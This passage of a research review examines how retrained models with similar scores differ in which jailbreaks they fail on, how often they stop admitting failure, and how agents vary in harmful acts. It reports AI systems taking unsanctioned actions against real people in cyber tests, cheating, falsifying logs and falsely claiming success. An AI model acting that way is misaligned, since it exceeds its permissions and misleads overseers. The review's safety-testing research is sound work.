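Lu and colleagues also did not test the straight lines between their branches. Borodin and colleagues ran the closest experiment. They trained copies of OLMo 2 models on different subjects for 20 billion tokens and then mixed the weights of each pair. When the copies came from a checkpoint at 20 billion tokens, the mixtures scored below the level interpolated from the two copies' scores. They scored roughly at that level when the checkpoint was at 400 billion tokens, and above it at 4 trillion. Lu and colleagues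 branched at 49 billion tokens, close to the checkpoint where mixing worked worst, but their branches trained separately on a fortieth as much text as Borodin's copies and so had less opportunity to move apart. Lu's branches are probably connected, but the evidence is weak because it comes from benchmark scores of other models.

It isn't known what the safety text changed. DPO moved the weights of the two main branches by almost exactly the same relative distance, so a smaller weight change doesn't explain why the safety branch kept its refusals. The safety branch may already have had a higher probability of refusing before DPO. The tests recorded only whether a model refused, so a model with a 99% chance of starting its response with a refusal and a model with a 60% chance would usually have received the same score. If DPO then lowered the log-odds of refusing by 2 in both models, the first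 would still refuse 93% of the time and the second only 17%. In that case, measuring the probabilities before DPO would have revealed the difference.

The difference may also lie in the models' internal representations and hardly show in their outputs. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found such a case among small models from separate runs, with pretraining losses within 5% of each other. They took a model that generalised poorly after fine-tuning and trained it to imitate one that generalised well. Imitating the better model's outputs left accuracy on new combinations at 7% after fine-tuning, but imitating its activations in one layer raised accuracy to about 28%.

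## Repeated runs of the same training recipe

Training a model again with a new seed changes only the random choices, and it usually produces another low-loss solution with a similar average score. But the two models can answer individual questions differently, and a large study from October 2026 found that the harmful requests models fail to refuse differ between runs. The studies of refusal didn't measure the loss along paths between the trained models, so any conclusion about connectivity drawn from them is an inference.

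### Similar scores, different answers

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the seed. Held-out accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Juneja and colleagues later found separate basins among these runs.

D'Amour and colleagues call the general problem underspecification. Many models are equally accurate on the training data and the usual tests, so an arbitrary choice such as the seed determines which one a run produces. The thermometer model is underspecified because its data determine only the sum of its two weights.

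However, some of the variation between runs is harmless. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argued that differences in accuracy mostly reflect the particular questions in the test. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and each run has an independent 50% chance of answering each of 100 of them correctly. Those 100 questions would give the runs' scores a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, even though every run would have the same accuracy on an unlimited supply of questions.

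Jordan fine-tuned the standard BERT model 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The top 15% of runs on one set of questions did only 0.09 percentage points better than average on another set. Across runs, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the distribution the test set was drawn from. For a larger BERT model, the figures were 2.24 and an estimated 2.08, so almost all of the variation between its runs reflected real differences in performance on that distribution.

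Test-set noise can't explain the 66-point range of results on swapped sentences. Independent toss-ups would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points, even on a test of only 100 sentences. The noise argument also applies only to average accuracy. In the toss-up example, two runs with the same true accuracy still disagree on about 50 of the 1,000 questions.

Disagreement of this kind is common among language models. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy was consistent across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model whose loss had spiked during training. To compare individual answers, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

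$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa fell from about 0.7 after the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps to about 0.5 at the end. If there are four possible answers and the models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on about 62% of the questions.

Similar collections exist for BERT (25 runs) and GPT-2 (ten runs). None of these models had learned to refuse harmful requests, so they can't be used to check whether one run's safety test results hold for another.

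### 150 models and 3,212 prompts

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model from a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would fail on the same jailbreaks as the first. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse.

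Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of pretrained models. It covers 25 data recipes, each a particular choice of text sources and filters, and includes three runs of each recipe with different seeds. Each model has a billion weights and was pretrained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers gave each model the same post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. This post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, including safety examples, and then DPO.

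Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or not. This gives a non-refusal rate for every prompt and model. The table compares pairs of models by what they have in common. A prompt "works reliably" on a model if its non-refusal rate is at least 90%, and two models give "opposite results" on a prompt if the rate is at least 90% for one and at most 10% for the other.

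| The two models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the other model | Prompts with opposite results, average per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 0.01 |
| Only a data recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% | 6.7 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 12.5 |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. A matching program given a model's pattern of failures on 50 randomly chosen prompts picked the right pretraining run out of 75 in 98% of cases. It identified the data recipe in only 24 of 50 cases when it had no other results from the same run, even with all the prompts.

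This limits what a developer can learn from attacking a single model. The prompts include 91 jailbreak templates, which are standard texts wrapped around different requests. The same template was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that differed in post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs.

Runs agreed more when the decision was easier. In the recipe that Chang and colleagues studied most closely, models from different runs had a correlation of 0.89 on plain harmful requests, 0.85 on harmless ones and 0.81 on jailbreaks. That fits the earlier suggestion that small differences between models matter most when the decision is close.

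### Correcting for noise and shared difficulty

These correlations are corrected values, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a non-refusal rate. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 11 points. Two identical models would therefore appear to differ. Chang and colleagues removed this effect by dividing the measured correlation $r$ between models $a$ and $b$ by how well each model agrees with itself:

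$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}},\qquad \rho=\frac{2h}{1+h}$$

To get $h$, they split a model's 20 answers to each prompt into two halves and correlated the rates from the halves. The second formula converts $h$ into the reliability $\rho$ of all 20 answers. In the main recipe, $\rho$ was about 0.945. Correcting for this raises the correlation from 0.930 to 0.984 for models from the same run, and from 0.767 to 0.811 for models from different runs.

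In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of twelve models with the same seeds, changing only how the computation was divided among processors. The corrected correlation between the originals and the repeats was 0.9999, so the correction doesn't leave an artificial gap between models that behave alike.

Even 0.811 may overstate how similar the runs are. Some jailbreaks work on nearly every model and some requests are easy to refuse, so any two models will agree to some extent. For the prompts built from templates, Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, leaving only the effect of each combination. The correlation then fell to about 0.42 between models from different runs but stayed near 0.95 between models from the same run.

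### Running the same seed again

Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, and the new runs did not reproduce the original model. After post-training, the correlation between models from these three runs averaged 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for runs with different seeds in this recipe than to the 0.985 for models that share a run.

The cause appears to be rounding, which can vary between runs because graphics processors can add numbers in a slightly different order each time. In a short test, the weights of such runs already differed after one training step. Training then amplifies the difference. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes the same sensitivity in image classifiers, where changing a single bit of one starting weight produced about as much variation in final performance as any other source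 of randomness. Training for longer didn't reduce the variation between runs, which was about the same after 2,000 passes through the data as after 50.

By the end of pretraining, the weights of the repeated runs had little in common. If two sets of weights have the same length as vectors and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, their distance divided by that length is

$$d=\sqrt{2-2c}$$

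Unrelated weights have a cosine near zero, so $d$ is about 1.41. Chang and colleagues measured 1.42 between runs with different seeds and 1.34 between the original run and its first repeat, whose cosine was 0.11. Both repeats ended with a loss on held-out text within 0.007 of 2.655, the average for the recipe's released runs. These solutions have almost equal loss, but their weights are far apart and they fail on different prompts.

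Two more runs took their starting weights from one seed and their data order from another. The correlation was 0.822 between runs that shared only the starting weights, 0.822 between runs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 between runs that shared neither. With so few runs, a small effect of starting weights or data order could have gone unnoticed.

### The classifier's errors and the size limit

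The classifier often mislabelled refusals as compliance. Two of the researchers labelled 400 answers by hand without seeing the classifier's labels. The classifier had identified nearly all the answers they considered compliant, but only 53% of the answers it labelled compliant really were. Correcting for this lowers the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%.

Such errors could also inflate the correlations between models from the same run, because these models often write nearly identical answers and the classifier may make the same mistake on both. The same two people labelled 1,200 answers from four models to check this. By their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher between models that shared a run than between models that didn't, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. The classifier's labels for the same answers gave a difference of 0.203. Models that share a run probably do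 behave more alike, but the size of the difference is much less certain than the narrow intervals in the main results suggest.

The labelling wasn't fully independent either. One of the two labellers had written down the study's predictions in advance, and when they resolved disagreements, the final label matched that person's about twice as often as the other's. But each labeller's original labels also showed a gap, of 0.144 and 0.124.

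The gap didn't depend on one set of safety examples, since it was nearly the same after Chang and colleagues replaced them with other public data. Whether it persists in much larger models is unknown. The gap in refusals may shrink with size, since it was 0.204 in models with 150 million weights, 0.211 with 300 million and 0.171 with a billion. But when the classifier labeled answers as harmful or not, the gap grew from 0.064 in the smallest models to 0.165 in the largest.

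Repeating a large pretraining run takes a lot of computing time. Another group used about 15,000 processor-hours for each of ten training runs of a seven-billion-weight model, and current frontier models are far larger. The models in this study were also trained without reinforcement learning, which commercial models usually receive and which reduced refusals in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

### The number of failures and the pattern of failures

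Two models can have a correlation of 0.984 without being equally safe. If one model's non-refusal rate were 10 points higher than the other's on every prompt, the correlation would be exactly 1. A new post-training seed can therefore change the number of failures but keep their pattern across prompts.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with one billion and seven billion weights on ordinary instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and data. They then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

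Part of that range is noise, because the test sampled the models' responses with some randomness. With 440 requests and an average near 0.78, this randomness gives each score a standard deviation of at most 0.02. The highest and lowest scores of five equally safe models would then differ by at most about 0.05 on average, so noise could explain roughly half of the observed gap.

Fraser and colleagues' main finding was that fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful for every combination of model and data they tested, and no seed reversed this result. The content of the data mattered more than the seed. The smaller model fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning on its own answers than after fine-tuning on human-written answers to the same questions.

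Chang and colleagues also found that the post-training seed affects the number of failures. They estimated that data recipes explain 49% of the variation in average non-refusal rates, pretraining runs 32%, and post-training seeds 19%. These shares are uncertain, and with a second classifier the pretraining run mattered more than the recipe. Still, the data recipe mattered more for the number of failures than for which prompts worked.

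These estimates show how many models a developer would have to test. Pretraining runs had a standard deviation $\sigma_R$ of 2.7 points and post-training seeds a standard deviation $\sigma_P$ of 2.1. With $n_R$ pretraining runs and $n_P$ post-training seeds for each, the standard error of a recipe's average non-refusal rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{n_R}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_Rn_P}}$$

One model gives an error of 3.4 points. Four post-training seeds on the same pretraining run reduce it only to 2.9, while three pretraining runs with one seed each reduce it to 2.0. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23% of the comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order from the ranking based on all the models.

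Changing the fine-tuning seed can also affect some behaviours but not others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a language model three times, with different seeds, to reason in Greek. The resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a set of Greek questions. The low-scoring model left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. But all three reasoned in Greek, the behaviour the training examples demonstrated most directly.

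### Whether this is a difference between basins

Two models post-trained from the same base are much more likely to be linearly connected than two models from separate pretraining runs. If this holds for the models Chang and colleagues studied, the pattern of failures differs little within a basin and considerably more between basins. But Chang and colleagues did not measure the loss barrier between any pair of models.

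The distances between models support the assumption. In a related model with a billion weights, Chang and colleagues found that two models post-trained with different seeds were 43 units apart after supervised fine-tuning, while two models from nearly unrelated starting weights were 4,955 apart. Song and Zheng's bound on the loss halfway between two models grows with the square of the distance between them, so for the same curvature it would be about 13,500 times looser for the distant pair. This makes a low barrier plausible for models that share a base, but it doesn't prove that the barrier is high for models that don't.

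Even if the assumption is right, the models may behave alike because they share a pretraining history rather than a basin. The same doubt applied to the fine-tuned image classifiers of Lubana and colleagues. But a shared history isn't enough by itself to make models behave alike. The branches that Lu and colleagues compared shared all but the last 1% of their pretraining, yet their refusal weakened by different amounts during DPO.

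Separate pretraining runs might also share a basin once their neurons are matched. Li and Shen used this matching to connect models about the size of Chang and colleagues' smallest models, which had a correlation of 0.784 between different runs. If matching also connected Chang and colleagues' models, two runs could lie in one basin and still fail on different prompts.

If curved low-loss paths join these runs, as they nearly do for small GPT-2 models, then all runs of a recipe lie in one connected region, and 0.811 measures how similar the models in it are. Chang and colleagues released their post-trained models, so other researchers could measure the loss barriers between them and compare those barriers with the differences in refusal.

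Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) found a similar pattern for cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two instruction sets, with three seeds each, and measured 32 biases. The fine-tuned models grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction set, and the seed added a little variation. However, the two pretrained models had different architectures and training texts. Separating the effect of the pretraining run from these differences requires repeating pretraining, as Chang and colleagues did.

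### What differs inside the models

Chang and colleagues traced part of the difference between runs to a single number per prompt. In each model, they found the direction in one layer's activations that best separated the averages for harmful and harmless instructions. The number is the prompt's position along this direction, which indicates how strongly the model represents the prompt as something to refuse.

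They then took a model $M$ and changed this position on every prompt to match a model $O$ from another run, using each model's own scale. If $M'$ is the changed model and $M_2$ shares a pretraining run with $M$, the share of the gap that the change closes is

$$\frac{r(M',O)-r(M,O)}{r(M,M_2)-r(M,O)}$$

The average over twelve pairs was 0.49, where 1 would mean that $M'$ resembled $O$ as closely as two models from one run resemble each other. Assigning the numbers to the wrong prompts made $M$ less like $O$, and the same change at another layer had almost no effect on average. In this recipe, about half of the difference between runs seems to come from how strongly each prompt triggers the same kind of signal, so the runs need not have learned different methods of refusing.

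Researchers who study a single model's internals can mistake differences between runs for effects of training. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) notes that recent work on how reinforcement learning changes a model's internals generally doesn't compare the changes with the variation between repeated runs. In one study that did repeat the training, the feature that had changed most out of 146 ranked first in only one of five runs.

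### A search for a better-behaved solution

The experiments so far compared whatever models the random seeds produced. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to reach a different solution. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, which causes emergent misalignment. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, since a different schedule might lead to a different minimum.

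They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss also behaved better. The table gives the largest difference in harmlessness among these pairs, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two sets of test questions.

| Number of questions | General user questions | Questions about harm |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 4.1 | not tested |
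| 320 | not tested | 2.1 |

If the differences between schedules came only from the choice of questions, they would shrink roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so going from 24 to 320 questions would reduce the difference of 15.7 to 4.3. The actual difference fell even further, so there is no sign of a substantial real difference between the schedules. A developer with only 24 questions might still have concluded that one schedule gave a much safer model. Runs with a lower training loss were generally more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.75 between loss and harmlessness on the 320 questions.

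Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima with the same problem. The first possibility would fit the idea that models in one basin behave alike. The second would mean that changing basins doesn't necessarily change behaviour. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the loss between the runs, which could help to distinguish these possibilities.

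The search in this experiment also used only one model and one set of bad advice, and every run started from the same weights, so its failure to find a better-behaved solution doesn't rule one out. The starting weights may matter more than the schedule. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different pretraining checkpoints on the same insecure programs, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

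### Path dependence

Alignment researchers call a training process path-dependent if incidental details, such as the order of the examples, substantially affect the final model's behaviour. If path dependence is high, two laboratories following the same recipe could get models with different safety problems, so one laboratory's results would be a worse guide to another's.

One argument for low path dependence is that if low-loss paths join most solutions, training might move along them to the same solution wherever it starts. The repeated runs by Chang and colleagues are evidence against relying on this argument. Even runs that began with identical weights and used the same data order ended far apart and failed on different prompts, though a low-loss path may well connect their solutions.

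In the runs of van der Wal and colleagues, models of every size began to give non-random answers after about 1,000 steps, regardless of the seed, but at the end of training they still disagreed on many individual questions. Training can therefore be path-independent in the order and timing of what a model learns but path-dependent in the model's final answers.

Fine-tuned versions of BERT fell into clusters, but those of RoBERTa did not. In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Robert Kirk proposed that longer pretraining leaves one set of features as the obvious choice for a new task, so every fine-tuning run uses that set. The largest language models are trained on their data only about once, and training stops well before their loss levels off. Kirk therefore predicted that fine-tuning them would be path-dependent, although less so for models trained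 on more text for their size.

The prediction relies partly on the claim that linearly connected models use similar features, which is not guaranteed, as discussed earlier. Kirk presents the argument as speculation and says experiments could test it.

The refusal results give the prediction mixed support. The pattern of failures was almost path-independent during post-training, with a correlation of 0.984 between seeds. Other behaviours can still depend on the fine-tuning seed, since the number of unsafe answers varied between Fraser and colleagues' runs, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos had one poor run. Chang and colleagues' models were also trained on 100 tokens per weight, so they may belong to the more consistent group that Kirk expected.

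According to Chang and colleagues, earlier studies of BERT found the opposite order, with a new pretraining seed adding less disagreement on the final task than a new fine-tuning seed. These results may not conflict, because fine-tuning BERT usually starts with a final layer of random weights, while the post-training seed of Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the examples. When Juneja and colleagues trained the final layer first, most of BERT's clusters disappeared, which suggests that the random layer was partly responsible for them.

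Chang and colleagues found no obvious groups among runs of the same recipe, whereas the BERT models seemed to fall into a few types. Correlations between runs ranged from 0.72 to 0.86, while those between models from one run were all above 0.96. If runs fell into a few types, a developer could test one or two models of each, but each pretraining run looked more like its own variant, so testing a few representatives could not cover them all.

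One could test Kirk's prediction directly by fine-tuning early and late checkpoints from one pretraining run, using many seeds for each, then measuring the loss barriers between the resulting models and how much their refusals differ. The checkpoints released by van der Wal and colleagues would allow this for small models.

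## Agents trained alike that act differently

Two models that give nearly the same answers to single prompts could act very differently over a long task, because each action changes an agent's next input. The most direct evidence comes from Minecraft, where agents fine-tuned from one model with the same settings were about equally capable, but one killed villagers roughly ten times as often as another. There is very little direct evidence for agents built on language models.

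### How small differences add up

Suppose two models, given the same inputs, choose different actions at a share $q$ of steps, and that the steps are independent. The probability that they part ways within $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If two agents choose different actions at 0.1% of steps, they have a 39% chance of doing so at least once within 500 steps and a 99% chance within 5,000.

Real steps aren't independent, because differences cluster where an agent is unsure what to do. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, an OpenAI agent with 250 million weights that learned Minecraft mostly from videos of people playing. When they switched off its attention heads (the parts that select which earlier frames to use) one at a time, its actions changed only where it was already uncertain. With a tree right in front of it, VPT often attacks with a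 probability above 99.99%, so a small change to the weights would rarely change what it does there.

Clustering of the steps where the models differ can greatly reduce the share of episodes in which they diverge. If the models differ on 0.1% of steps, a 500-step episode contains 0.5 differing steps on average. If those steps came in groups of ten, the models would diverge in only 5% of episodes, compared with 39% if the steps occurred independently.

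Differences in behavior can also be harmless, since two agents can take different routes to the same tree. An agent that samples its actions from a probability distribution will also behave differently from one run to the next. Jucys and colleagues gave VPT the same choice between two villagers several times, and it took different paths, once turning round and walking the other way. A fair comparison of two models therefore requires measuring how often each outcome occurs over many trials.

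### How much one model varies

An agent with fixed weights scores differently from trial to trial. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using 60,000 attempts to fix software bugs. They combined three language models with two scaffolds (programs that let a model run commands and show it the results) and two temperatures (settings for how randomly the model picks its words). Each of the twelve combinations attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. Across the combinations, the highest of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the lowest.

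Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, didn't remove the variation. Rounding still differs slightly between runs, partly because the processors group requests differently. In one task, two runs at temperature zero wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased the next thought differently. One run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

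Luck on individual tasks is enough to explain swings of this size. If an agent had an independent 34.4% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, its scores would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The agent that averaged 34.4% had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is lower because it solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. A single attempt at one of the 37% it solved only some of the time reveals little about the model.

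The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, affected results far more than chance did. One model, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. Two models can therefore be compared fairly only if they use the same scaffold.

*Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reports that 36% of paired episodes on four tasks ended differently when a single weight in a robot's control network was changed. These differences may not be due to the edit, because in a companion study 45% to 58% of paired episodes ended differently with no change to the weights. Over seven tasks, the robot succeeded in 117 of 240 episodes both with and without the edit, gaining 37 successes and losing 37 others.

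### Separating models from trials

To tell whether retrained models differ, one has to test several of them several times each. Write the result of trial $j$ with model $i$ as

$$y_{ij}=\mu+m_i+e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all models, $m_i$ is how far model $i$'s true average lies from it, and $e_{ij}$ is the luck of that trial. With $n$ trials per model, the variance of the models' measured averages is

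$$\sigma_M^2+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_M$ is the standard deviation between models and $\sigma_T$ the standard deviation between trials of one model. Repeated trials give an estimate of $\sigma_T$, and subtracting its contribution to the observed variance leaves $\sigma_M^2$. For example, suppose retrained agents do something harmful in 30% of episodes on average, and each agent has 100 episodes. Chance alone would give their measured rates a standard deviation of 4.6 points. If the observed standard deviation is 10 points, the agents' true rates have a standard deviation of about 8.9 points.

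*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) uses a design of this kind for language-model agents that do machine-learning research. It trains three models at each of two sizes, each with a different seed, and tests every model with three evaluation seeds. This separates the two sources of variation, but three models per size give only a rough estimate of $\sigma_M$. Even if the trials had no noise, a 95% interval would run from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

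Removing the noise from the trials also separates it from the effect of different weights. *From Acting to Learning* (2026) retested two stored checkpoints of its agents, and each got the same success rate and number of steps as before. It also retrained four agents, each with the same starting point, settings and processors as before. All four ended with different weights, and their success rates changed by 0, 1.6, 1.6 and 4.7 points. If evaluation is as repeatable for these agents as for the two stored ones, the changes come from the weights. But with 64 episodes per test, 4.7 points is only three episodes, and the difference might disappear on a fresh set of tasks.

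Bjarnason and colleagues give the number of runs needed to detect a difference $\Delta$ between two agents whose scores have standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$n\ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. These runs can show only that two particular models differ, not how much a third model trained the same way would differ from them.

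Rare behaviour takes many more runs to measure. Britain's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. The chance of this varied between models, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions. For a model with the average chance of 8% per run, a test of ten runs would miss the behaviour 43% of the time. To distinguish a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs from one that does so in 3%, a developer would need about 765 runs of each.

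Small samples can also make a rare behavior look common. Jucys and colleagues gave VPT enough logs to build a crafting table. On the first try, the agent picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees. They ran over 500 more episodes before they saw this again.

### 140 versions of one Minecraft agent

VPT also has a more serious fault. When a villager in brown clothes stands still under leaves, the agent can mistake it for a tree trunk and punch it to death. Jucys and colleagues tested this by fencing a villager in with invisible blocks, because villagers under ordinary trees quickly ran away. VPT killed the villager in about 30% of episodes.

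*MultiSTEVE-1s*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is a collection of 140 versions of VPT fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers kept the hyperparameters (settings such as the step size) fixed and varied only the randomness of training. The agents were similarly capable on ordinary tasks. But in one setting unlike those they trained on, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50% of the time. Ordinary tasks would not have revealed this difference.

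Comparing only the two most extreme agents in a large collection exaggerates how much the agents differ, especially when each is tested on few episodes. If 140 identical agents each had a 25% chance of killing the villager, testing each on 20 episodes would produce rates from about 0% to 50% by luck alone. With 400 episodes each, the rates would range from about 19% to 31%, so a 45-point gap would have to come mostly from real differences between the agents.

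Some runs differed only in the last bit of one starting weight, the smallest change a computer can make to it. The resulting agents acted nearly as differently from one another as agents whose starting weights and data were fully re-randomised. This agrees with earlier findings on image classifiers and on Chang and colleagues' repeated pretraining runs, in which rounding changed the weights by only 2.5 parts per million after the first step.

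The two groups of agents could also look equally varied if most of the measured difference between agents were trial noise, which would be about the same in both groups however similar the agents' weights were. Comparing two batches of episodes from a single agent would show how much of the difference is noise, as the reruns did for the robots.

Several of the agents' attention heads kept the roles they had in VPT, but different agents, and different checkpoints of one agent, varied in how strongly they attended to the same important frame. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in refusal, where much of the difference between runs was in the strength of a signal that the models shared.

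The abstract of *MultiSTEVE-1s* reports that the agents have similar ability, which is a weaker claim than equal training loss, and mentions no test of connectivity. All 140 agents started from VPT, so low-loss paths between them are plausible, and many of the agents may be linearly connected. Other researchers could check this with the collection's more than 1,000 training checkpoints.

Equal loss might be poor evidence of how agents will act. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) studies agents that rely on a world model, a network that learns to predict the results of actions. In eight runs with identical code but different random seeds, the performance of five agents collapsed during training while the loss on validation data kept improving. Among the runs compared in detail, the one with the worst late validation loss earned by far the most reward.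 On a second task, none of the same eight seeds led to a collapse, so the problem depends on the task as well as on the run.

### Language models that stop admitting failure

The closest evidence for language models comes from single answers rather than long tasks. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first trained small models to admit when they had failed to solve a problem. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, mostly on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. The reward depended only on whether the solution was correct, not on whether the model admitted failure.

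The table gives the lowest and highest results from repeated runs. The 32-billion-weight model had no initial training in admitting failure, so the researchers asked it to do so in the prompt.

| Model | What varied | Runs | Problems solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Seed | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo-2-1B | Seed | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Repeated training | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |
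| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rounding only | 6 | 33–46% | 19–85% |

An average over runs would have hidden these differences. In the first row, the models admitted 63% of their failures on average, down from 68% before reinforcement learning, but ten runs ended above the starting level and ten below it. A developer who trained only one model could have concluded that reinforcement learning made it more candid or much less candid, depending on the run.

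In the last row, Feng and colleagues kept the seed and the data order and changed only how the computer divided each batch. With exact arithmetic the training would have been identical, so the differences came from rounding. When they repeated the training five times with the same division, the results matched to the last bit.

Models could also diverge after sharing the first half of reinforcement learning. The researchers saved the complete state of a run at that point and continued it ten times, changing only the random sampling of the model's later answers. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the final models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. The spread was typically smaller, with a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

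Feng and colleagues attribute the variation to how weakly training constrains the behaviour. To test this, they trained models on examples that sometimes contained the phrase "Thanks for the question", with nothing in the prompt to indicate when to use it. After reinforcement learning, the models used the phrase anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Without the marker, use of the phrase was underspecified, like the individual weights in the thermometer model.

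Feng and colleagues reduced this variation by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model's outputs on failed answers. The standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 19 points to 9. Part of this drop came from slower learning. At a checkpoint where the models without the penalty solved as many problems as those with it, their standard deviation was 14. In a model with seven billion weights, the penalty cut the standard deviation from 28 points to 9, and false claims of success fell from 27% of failures to 14%.

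Smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi models didn't show such a large spread. The main comparisons match models by the share of problems they solve, not by loss, and don't test whether the runs are connected.

### Equal ability, different training data

No known study retrains one language-model agent many times and compares how safely the copies act over long tasks. The closest comparison by a large laboratory also changed the training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Researchers trained one version on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training, and they didn't differ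 significantly in general ability.

On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the versions differed as expected, with the one trained on good behaviour doing best. The differences mostly faded in agentic tests, which measured whether a model secretly broke rules or cheated on a coding task it could not solve honestly. Averaged over these tests, the three versions did not differ significantly, though their order varied from test to test. The version trained on good behaviour did best on tests of collusion between agents and of falsifying logs, but worst on one that involved checking long documents.

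OpenAI trained only one model of each kind, so we can't tell whether the mixed results on single tests come from the documents, the randomness of training or noise in the trials. The similar averages do suggest that later training can override an earlier difference. In the refusal experiments of Lu and colleagues, by contrast, branches with almost equal scores diverged during later training. Those experiments used much smaller models, though, and measured refusals of single requests.

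### Snapshots tested by laboratories

Developers and government institutes also test checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model in development. Published cases of two checkpoints acting differently are rare, and the clearest one concerns ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Anthropic announced in April. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. That checkpoint completed one simulated cyberattack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, according to results quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

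Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to measure such a difference well. If two equally able checkpoints each made ten attempts at the harder simulation and succeeded three times in total, all three successes would come from the newer one 11% of the time. The newer checkpoint may also have had more training, in which case the comparison is between two stages of one model's training, not two equally good solutions.

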